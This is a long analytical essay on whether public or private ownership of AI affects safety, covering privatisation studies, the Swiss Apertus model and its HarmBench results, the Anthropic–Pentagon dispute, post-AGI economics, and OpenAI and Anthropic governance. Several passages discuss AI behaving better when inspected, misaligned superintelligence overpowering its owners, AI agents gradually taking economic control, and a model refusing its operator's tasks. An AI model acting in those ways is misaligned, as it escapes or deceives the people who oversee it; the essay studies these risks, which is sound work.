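Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky did not see the study as a simple argument for privatisation. He said that selling public services could reduce accountability, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger reasons to obey the law.

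The third industry is nuclear power. Around the year 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires and fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, their workers received less radiation, and they produced more electricity.

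Hausman thinks this happened because accidents became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money each day it stands idle. The old utilities had less to lose, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

Many of the utilities already had private shareholders, so the sales did not turn state reactors into private ones. The way the reactors earned money also changed at the same time as their owner. The improvement is also in doubt. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) reports that it becomes much smaller after corrections to the data and methods, and that the effect on emergency shutdowns is not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The sales probably didn't increase the number of ordinary malfunctions, but they may not have reduced it either. Neither study could measure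 the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare.

The studies' results differ partly because the owners had different things to lose. A nursing home gets about three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and its patients mostly choose it for its location, so it can save money by employing fewer assistants and lose few customers. A reactor that breaks down stops earning money. A public water utility keeps its customers whatever it does, and often isn't fined when it breaks the rules.

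AI companies are like the reactor owners when a fault takes their product offline or makes it useless, but more like the nursing homes when the harm is hard for customers to see, as may happen when a company shortens its safety tests.

Hausman thinks her result depended on a strict regulator that could shut down an unsafe reactor. Nuclear inspectors know fairly well what a safe reactor looks like, while AI inspectors would first have to agree on what to look for. A sufficiently capable AI might also behave better because it was being inspected, which a reactor can't do. If the government owned the laboratory, the inspector would be another part of the same government. Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that the inspector might hesitate to punish a public laboratory for a fault that would get a private one fined.

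### What a public laboratory built

Switzerland provides more direct evidence about AI. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an AI model that comes in two sizes and that anyone can download. They trained it with public money on the centre's Alps supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips at once.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained *Apertus* on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, including copies made before the owner opted out. They also filtered out personal information and abusive language.

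To stop the model from reciting its sources, the model's developers did not score it on some of the words in each passage during training. When they tried to make it continue 10,672 passages from old books, it came close to reciting only 22. All 22 were from famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, that appear on many websites in slightly different versions.

The laboratory also published its code, its data scripts and copies of the model from different stages of training, so outsiders can check nearly everything it did. A company has commercial reasons to keep these things secret and to train on whatever it can get. But developers outside the state can make the same choices as the laboratory. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI, for example, also publishes its training data.

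Public ownership made less difference to how Hernández-Cano and colleagues aligned the model. After training it on about four million example conversations, they adjusted it to favour answers that scored well. An existing model built on Meta's Llama scored the answers to ordinary questions. For controversial questions, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, drawing on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus. One principle requires that people keep ultimate control and that the AI show no sign of seeking power or preserving itself. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated from 1 to 9 how well each answer to these questions followed the charter.

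Apertus's developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Excluding people who were unsure, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed with each principle. Most companies have done less to ask the public what it wants, although few people would reject principles such as giving clear answers or preventing harm. The survey can't show whether Apertus follows the charter. A rating from 1 to 9 is a proxy objective, as users' thumbs-up ratings were for GPT-4o.

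The safety test results don't divide neatly by owner either. The table gives some of Hernández-Cano and colleagues' results. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including ones that use tricks to get round its training. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises subtly hateful text.

| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that worked (lower is better) | Hateful text judged correctly (higher is better) |
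|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European consortium with public funding | 8.0% | 82.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Non-profit institute | 22.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.6% | 86.2% |

Apertus resisted harmful requests better than Meta's and Google's models but much worse than Alibaba's. The rate at which it complied with such requests fell to 10.3 per cent when people asked directly, without any tricks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make it resist tricks, because anyone who downloads the model can train its safeguards away. They left that to whoever deploys it, and advised against using it without extensive further alignment and testing.

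That advice is sensible, but it means that a public laboratory left some of the safety work to others. Publishing a model lets more people look for its faults, but the developer can't withdraw it if someone finds a serious one. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

None of these tests puts Apertus in charge of a long task and gives it a reason to misbehave, as Anthropic's blackmail scenario does. Apertus is also far less capable than the best commercial models. So it shows that a public developer can make different choices about data and openness, but not whether such a developer would be more careful with a system that might escape its control.

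### When the government wanted fewer limits

The Swiss developers wrote human control into their charter. In the United States, the military demanded that Anthropic remove limits it had placed on its own AI. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

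Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the later court ruling that on 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

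Anthropic told the court that it had given up every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in November that the company's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do".

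Michael's side argues from democracy as well as convenience. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but they have no such power over Anthropic.

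Anthropic replies that the government was punishing it for what it had said about AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic's worry about surveillance weakens the argument from democracy, because a government that can watch its critics closely is harder to vote out.

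The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about the result. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under one of them, which applies only when an adversary might commit sabotage or subversion. She ruled that openly enforcing the terms of a contract was neither, and that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim".

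On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority decided that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its reasons are good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

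At a hearing in May, the same two judges had said the Pentagon also had reason to be wary because nobody can fully predict what a model will do, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Alignment researchers share this worry, though it applies to any supplier's model and would also apply to one the Pentagon trained itself.

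On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had overturned several similar rulings that had favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

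The dispute reverses the usual roles in Hart and colleagues' theory, where the private owner ignores harm to the public and the government objects. Here the private owner kept a safeguard even though the safeguard was costing it money. Chiang was thinking of companies with shareholders to please when he predicted that buyers would reject an AI that refused to do harmful things, but the buyer in this dispute was an army.

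The case also shows that whether a system is misaligned depends on who counts as its operator. If Claude refuses to run an autonomous weapon, it is doing what Anthropic trained it to do, but it is misaligned from the point of view of the commander who gave it the task. Aligning it more closely with the commander's wishes would remove the refusal and leave everyone else relying on the commander's judgement.

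One dispute isn't enough to show that companies are generally more careful than governments. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military for many other purposes, and the Pentagon used it in the war with Iran even after the talks failed. The company could also change its policy, especially now that it has public shareholders, although its charter allows it to consider more than their profits. Congress could prevent the two uses more reliably by banning them for every supplier. Without such a law, a government that owned Anthropic could have ordered the engineers to remove the limits, and those who objected could have done little except resign.

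## Whether ownership matters once AI can replace human labour

Threatening to resign works only while the employer needs the employee. If AI could do the work of Anthropic's engineers, or of soldiers and tax collectors, whoever controlled it could ignore their objections. Some writers conclude that ownership will then matter more than ever. Others think shares will be worthless if the AI doesn't obey the shareholders. The importance of ownership therefore depends largely on whether direct alignment succeeds.

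### If AI obeys its owners

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that AGI would be dangerous even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted. An operator with few rivals would gain more power from it than from any existing weapon or surveillance network. A dictator could use it to watch his opponents and fight his neighbours without needing a loyal army. He might also let the system handle more and more threats by itself, until nobody could regain control of those decisions.

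Friederich uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which almost disappears once people know how to build an obedient system. Obedient AGI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the systems exist. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 0.1 per cent a year it would be about 10 per cent. Friederich thinks catastrophic abuse is almost certain in time, but that holds only if the yearly risk stays well above zero, and societies sometimes learn to restrain their rulers, which would lower that risk.

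Public ownership would not remove this danger. Friederich considers letting only elected leaders use the most powerful systems, under strict rules, but an obedient system would not resist a leader who broke them. He tentatively prefers AGI with social alignment but not direct alignment. It would answer to no particular operator and work more like a constitutional court, respecting people's rights and refusing to let anyone take control of it. The obvious difficulty is that developers would have to get the system's goals right before giving it the independence to refuse correction.

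Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that rich people often struggle to turn money into results because the most talented people are rare, hard to recognise and attached to projects of their own. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far surpassed it. But if an AI could do the work of a brilliant researcher, anyone with enough chips could run copies of it. Money would buy talent directly, and people without money would lose the main thing they have to sell, their labour.

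Laine worries less about poverty than about power. Since the Industrial Revolution, competition between states has given governments selfish reasons to treat people well, because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. Workers could also strike. Once AI does the work and the fighting, a government might still pay everyone a basic income, but only out of kindness, and citizens could do little if it stopped. Socialists give much the same answer to Chiang's point about Denmark, but Laine doesn't share their criticism of markets and thinks capitalism has served ordinary people fairly well because it depended on them.

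### How the owners' share could grow

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because extra capital has been of limited use without more labour; a third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulated more capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose, so the share of income going to capital stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

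The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when one becomes cheaper. In a standard model where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and the two start out equally important,

income of machine owners ÷ income of workers = (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

With one machine per worker, workers and machine owners each get half of the output. If the number of machines grows a hundredfold, the owners' share falls to 1 per cent when σ is 0.5, but rises to 91 per cent when σ is 2. In the second case, output grows about thirtyfold and wages more than fivefold, so workers have more to spend but receive a far smaller share of output.

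Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, has been low in the United States. They expect AI and robots to raise it above 1, because machines would no longer need people to operate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that the owners' share of income approaches 100% in its model, whether or not the economy can easily substitute one task for another.

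Once AI can replace human labour, who owns the machines determines who has an income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. With full automation and no redistribution, the income figure might reach 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

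Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, sums up Laine's version as permanent stagnation. If everyone has equally good AI advice about investing, everyone's savings grow at the same rate and nobody overtakes anyone else. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, partly because the fastest-growing companies often accept money only from large investors. If one family starts with a hundred times as much as another and earns 25 per cent a year while the other earns 20, it will have about 340 times as much after 30 years.

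Trammell and Patel are more hopeful than Laine about politics. They think governments could redistribute more freely once they no longer had to reward hard work, and that ordinary people might keep some power even if nobody needed their labour, because technology would let them do great damage. This would be an alarming basis for democracy, and it may not work. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi endorses a reply from the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's share of useful violence to fall to nothing along with their share of capital.

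### What economists dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising share of income for owners is very different from a share that reaches 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must replace people perfectly at every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital can do that only if each new machine earns more than it costs to own, however many machines already exist.

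Obsolescence makes that harder, because the rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's chips less valuable. Albrecht thinks the most advanced hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year, so an investor who wanted a 3 per cent profit would need the hardware to earn 33 per cent. In the economy above with σ at 2, an extra machine earns 50 per cent a year at first, falling towards 25 per cent as more machines are added. An investor who needed only 10 per cent would never stop buying, but one who needed 33 per cent would stop at about ten machines per worker, when owners were getting 76 per cent of income.

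This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's endpoint but a weaker one to their worry, because a fall in labour's share to 24 per cent would still be enormous. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell only from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. It also estimates that more automation would raise average wages even as labour's share fell further. Nobody can infer the future value of σ from past data. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that economists dispute σ's size and whether it is stable, and that much of the measured rise in capital's share may come from housing and high mark-ups rather than from productive machines.

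Restrepo (*We Won't be Missed*, 2025) agrees that labour's share of income goes to zero but thinks workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, while people may keep jobs in fields such as hospitality. A worker cannot earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace her. If replacing a nurse took £60,000 worth of computing a year, her pay could not rise above that, however much the economy grew.

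Restrepo argues that total wages don't fall because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much as a group. This assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with data centres for land and electricity, it might not be able to afford them, which is MIRI's objection to relying on comparative advantage. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help produce more energy and make more land usable. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that labour income can survive near-complete automation if capital grows enough or technology makes the remaining human work sufficiently productive.

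Trammell examines another way for labour to keep its share in a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People may want some things, such as live concerts, because a person provides them. In his example, satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is machine-made goods and L is human performance. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction, but people get tired of them. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

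Trammell still doubts that this would happen. Companies invent new goods as well as making more of the old ones, and intelligent machines would invent more. Although nobody else could make Coca-Cola's original drink, its share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept introducing alternatives. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on what machines offer. Even if concerts did dominate the economy, a few stars might earn most of the money.

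The dispute affects what governments should do. Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that if savers insist on a certain return after tax, the tax will lead them to invest less, leaving fewer machines per worker and lower wages. His objection matters most while people still live on wages, and it leaves out what the government does with the revenue. Zvi points out that in an economy as rich as the one Trammell and Patel describe, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort if people still had the power to collect it.

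### If AI doesn't obey its owners

Zvi mainly objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that people remain the main holders of capital and that property rights survive. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on those rights to waving a crayon note at the sea. A house deed works because courts and police enforce it. If a superintelligence could defeat the police, a billionaire's shares in the company that built it would be no more secure than a pension fund's.

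In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that people own all the capital when AI takes over the economy and that everything stays peaceful. He compares these owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who controlled most wealth and politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance within one or two centuries.

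Beren thinks landowners lost their economic dominance because the new fortunes came from factories and railways, and landowners couldn't tell which ventures would succeed. Industrialists kept much of the gain and reinvested it. AI agents that could hold property might do the same. By Beren's reasoning, if the original owners kept 99 per cent of the value in each round of growth, they would have 37 per cent of the economy after 100 rounds. If they kept half, they would have about 0.1 per cent after ten. They might lose control even sooner, because investors already find it hard to supervise human managers, and AI agents would be faster and cleverer than their owners.

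The calculation is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it assumes that all wealth changes hands in every round and that none of it returns to the original owners. Beren also expects people to grow much richer in absolute terms during this period, but their share of the economy, and with it their say over the future, would shrink.

Readers of a later copy of the essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, questioned the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another that some aristocrats became industrialists themselves. A third replied that hardly any of the old landowning class still lives on rent. The British case supports both sides. From the 1870s, cheap American grain cut farm rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. Yet the Grosvenor family still owns much of two of London's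 most expensive districts. The landowners lost power faster than wealth, perhaps because the people who replaced them also owned property and wanted the courts to protect it.

Medieval Egypt is a closer parallel to owners who lose control to their own defenders. Its sultans bought slave soldiers called Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and took over the state. But millions of pensioners live on shares in companies they don't help run, and managers keep paying them. Owners who contribute nothing can keep their property for a long time if whoever commands the police has a reason to uphold their claims.

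All these precedents also involve people with their own ambitions. One of Beren's critics argued that if developers solved alignment at a competitive price, each aristocrat would in effect have industrialists who worked only for him. The aristocrats would then probably have kept their position. Beren sees little commercial reason to build AI agents independent of human wishes, and expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or people gradually giving them more autonomy. So his comparison mostly describes a slow, peaceful failure of direct alignment.

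### When no system rebels

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control without a coup or any sudden leap in what AI can do. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over those roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Their influence as voters and consumers may also weaken, because it depended on their being needed.

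A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in its citizens' health and education. If AI companies replaced most workers over 20 years and became the main taxpayers, a minister choosing between a new hospital and a new power station for data centres would lose revenue by choosing the hospital. AI advisers would write the budget, because they would be better at it, and AI-written news would shape what voters thought of it. If one country insisted on slower human decisions, its rivals would grow faster. All of this could happen with every AI system doing what its operator asked.

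*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats this as the default outcome even if developers solve direct alignment, the problem of aligning AI with its users and makers. The socialist account explains much of the process, since companies replace workers to save money and then lobby for laws that suit them. But a ministry or an army could also start it, and public ownership would not stop a country that kept people in charge from falling behind. The process doesn't clearly benefit the owners either, since they may end up approving decisions they can no longer understand. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it is a failure of social alignment, though it might eventually harm even the operators.

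Some critics doubt the last step, because people who own AI that tells them the truth could notice that things were going badly and change course. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing isn't enough, and point to AI companies that keep racing despite their own warnings. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, a discussion of the paper, expected power to end up with a small group of people, or with AI misaligned in the ordinary way, rather than slipping away from everyone. Assets such as power stations would still have owners, and an obedient AI would presumably tell its owner how to keep them.

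Critics also complain that the theory is vague about how much control people have now. Most citizens of a democracy couldn't reliably get a particular data centre switched off even if a majority wanted it. The philosopher Bales (2024) adds in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that AI systems could gain power without people losing it, and that a dictator's loss of control is different from a people's loss of democratic control. Machines that took decisions away from a dictator might leave his subjects no less powerful.

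The theory is strongest where rivalry prevents anyone from stopping alone. If all governments could agree to keep people in certain jobs, such as judging and commanding troops, obedient AI would make the agreement easier to carry out. Without an agreement, it would help each government compete more effectively.

### Four combinations

The two problems give four possible outcomes. In the table, "broad ownership" means that most people share both the income from AI and the right to decide how to use it. A public wealth fund that paid everyone a dividend would share only the income, so a small group could still make the decisions.

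| | What ownership critics expect | What alignment researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, narrow ownership | The rich no longer need workers, and everyone else depends on their charity | People avoid a machine takeover, but a few hold dangerous power |
| Aligned AI, broad ownership | People share the gains and need to work less | The best outcome, if the owners don't gradually hand over their decisions |
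| Misaligned AI, narrow ownership | Companies release faulty systems for profit and the public suffers the damage | Weak systems cause accidents, and a superintelligence defeats its owners as well |
| Misaligned AI, broad ownership | Less haste and more public control make the faults easier to correct | Weak systems may do less harm, but a superintelligence defeats everyone just the same |

The sharpest disagreement is in the last row. Ownership critics such as Workers Power expect broad ownership to give people time to fix a misaligned system, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to stop them. For weaker systems, such as a town's faulty hospital software, the critics are probably right that giving patients a say helps.

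Broad ownership and alignment each make the other more valuable, as an example with invented scores illustrates. An aligned superintelligence scores 100 under broad ownership and 30 under narrow ownership, while a misaligned one scores 0 whoever owns it. Moving from narrow to broad ownership raises the expected score by 35 points if the chance of alignment is 50 per cent, but by only 7 if the chance is 10 per cent. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points adds 10 points under broad ownership and 3 under narrow ownership.

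Each improvement therefore makes the other more valuable. Ownership hardly matters to someone as pessimistic about alignment as MIRI's leaders, unless a new owner would make alignment more likely or refuse to build the system. Someone who thought permanent rule by a few owners was as bad as extinction would change the 30 to 0, and aligning AI for those owners would then be worth nothing.

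## Proposals to change who owns AI

AI companies can promise some of their profit or control to someone other than their investors without a new law, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give the American public half the shares in every large AI company. Others want the state, workers or independent trusts to own the companies outright.

| Change | Who would decide | Who would receive the income | Harm it is most likely to reduce |
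|---|---|---|---|
| A company charter with a mission | Directors, many of whom a foundation or trust appoints | Mostly investors and staff | Unsafe releases for quick profit |
| A small public stake without votes | The same people as now | Mostly the same people, with a little for the public | Inequality, slightly |
| Half the voting shares for the public | Existing owners and a public commission together | Half goes to the public | Inequality, and some harm to outsiders |
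| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | Risks that owners take for private gain |
| Workers' control | The company's staff, or workers and users more widely | The same group | Harm to whoever has a vote |
| Purpose trusts | Trustees with a stated purpose | The purpose, such as health care or research | Harms that the purpose covers |

Most of these proposals mainly shift either control of AI or income from it, and the two help with different harms. A yearly cheque would help a clerk who had lost her job to software, but it wouldn't let her or anyone else delay the release of an unsafe model.

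### OpenAI's charter since 2015

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, together pledged $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. A non-profit has no shareholders to press it for returns, but it can't sell shares to pay for computers. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a company that could take investors' money. The non-profit kept control of the company and capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit.

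The cap did little to weaken the profit motive in ordinary circumstances, because someone who invested $10 million could still make $1 billion. It would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, for example by building an AI that could do most of the world's work.

OpenAI's non-profit board was also supposed to control the company, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign for his return by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

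In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call such directors "guardians" because they can overrule investors for the sake of a mission and answer to nobody else. The two Harvard legal scholars know of only one earlier case with a similar built-in conflict. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

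Fried and Reiter think the guardians at both companies hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. OpenAI's directors apparently acted partly out of concern for safety, but several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start rivals. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much, whereas most critics worry that they will do too little.

Two cases are not many, and the ice-cream directors had managed to settle their differences with Unilever in private for about 20 years. The events at OpenAI also fit the more common worry. Its directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because Microsoft and the staff could take the people and the money elsewhere. A charter that denies investors a vote still can't stop them from leaving. Fried and Reiter mention Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which avoid this conflict because they have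 a mission but no outside investors. An AI laboratory would find it hard to do without such investors, given that OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round alone.

OpenAI adopted its present form on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27, and employees and other investors 47. The restructuring removed the cap on returns. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

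Replacing the cap with a fixed share changed how much the public might gain. Suppose investors had put in $1 billion under the old rules and received every payment until they reached a cap of $100 billion. If OpenAI paid out $50 billion in total, investors would have received all of it, whereas a 26 per cent share gives the Foundation $13 billion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $900 billion under the cap, but its 26 per cent share gives it only $260 billion, before any extra shares. In this example, the Foundation does better under the new rules as long as total payments stay below about $135 billion. It does worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

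The Foundation still appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can block decisions on safety and security. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected the current board. Fried told the magazine that the directors were no more constrained than those of 2023, though he didn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the company as a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, that the controls create friction, but in response to the wrong events.

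The Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to want OpenAI to grow, because blocking a profitable product would reduce the value of its own endowment. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a New York Times finding that the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. That may not reflect reluctance to give, since it started the year with only $14 million and can't spend shares without selling them.

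Patagonia, the clothing company, avoids this by separating votes from money. According to Variant's *AI Governance*, a trust that owns 2 per cent of the company holds all the votes, and a non-profit that pays for climate work owns the other 98 per cent. Because its stake is so small, the trust can turn down a profitable plan without losing much.

Despite its mission, OpenAI has moved into the kind of business that Mark was in. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects advertising to be its largest source of revenue by 2030. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, but Altman later postponed the sale.

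Musk tried to reverse the whole change in court. He claimed OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a charity, but OpenAI denied making such a promise. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove Altman from his post. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to give the non-profit up to $150 billion.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, adopting the jury's advisory verdict that he had sued too late. Because the dismissal rested on the delay, no court has ruled on whether a charity may turn itself into a business in this way, though Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal. The two attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's new structure have had more influence on it than Musk's lawsuit.

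### Anthropic's trust and its share sale

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. When OpenAI's board crisis alarmed Anthropic's investors and customers, its general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the body that oversees it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no share of the profits. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds a single special share, which it can't sell and which lets it elect some of the directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors the trust had appointed became a majority of the board only in April 2026.

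In May, Fried and Reiter wrote that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can abolish the trust and remove its directors, a limit on the trust that they call a "kill switch". They think this power makes the trustees less likely to wreck the company, but also less likely to stand up to investors when it matters.

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion. The sale gave the public shares but little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, while a single share, held by a company that the seven founders control, carries the other 50.1 per cent. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share's votes. If the kill switch counts votes in the same way, outside investors can no longer use it without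 the founders' help.

The trust does not fully control its majority on Anthropic's board. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes a seven-seat board on which the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee the founders are likely to control. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could replace three directors on their own authority, but they would need a fourth vote for a majority.

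The founders therefore have more power over Anthropic than either its investors or its trust. Their controlling share pays them nothing, but each founder also has more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Unlike the trust, they therefore have a financial interest in how they vote, though they may care more about safety than about another billion dollars.

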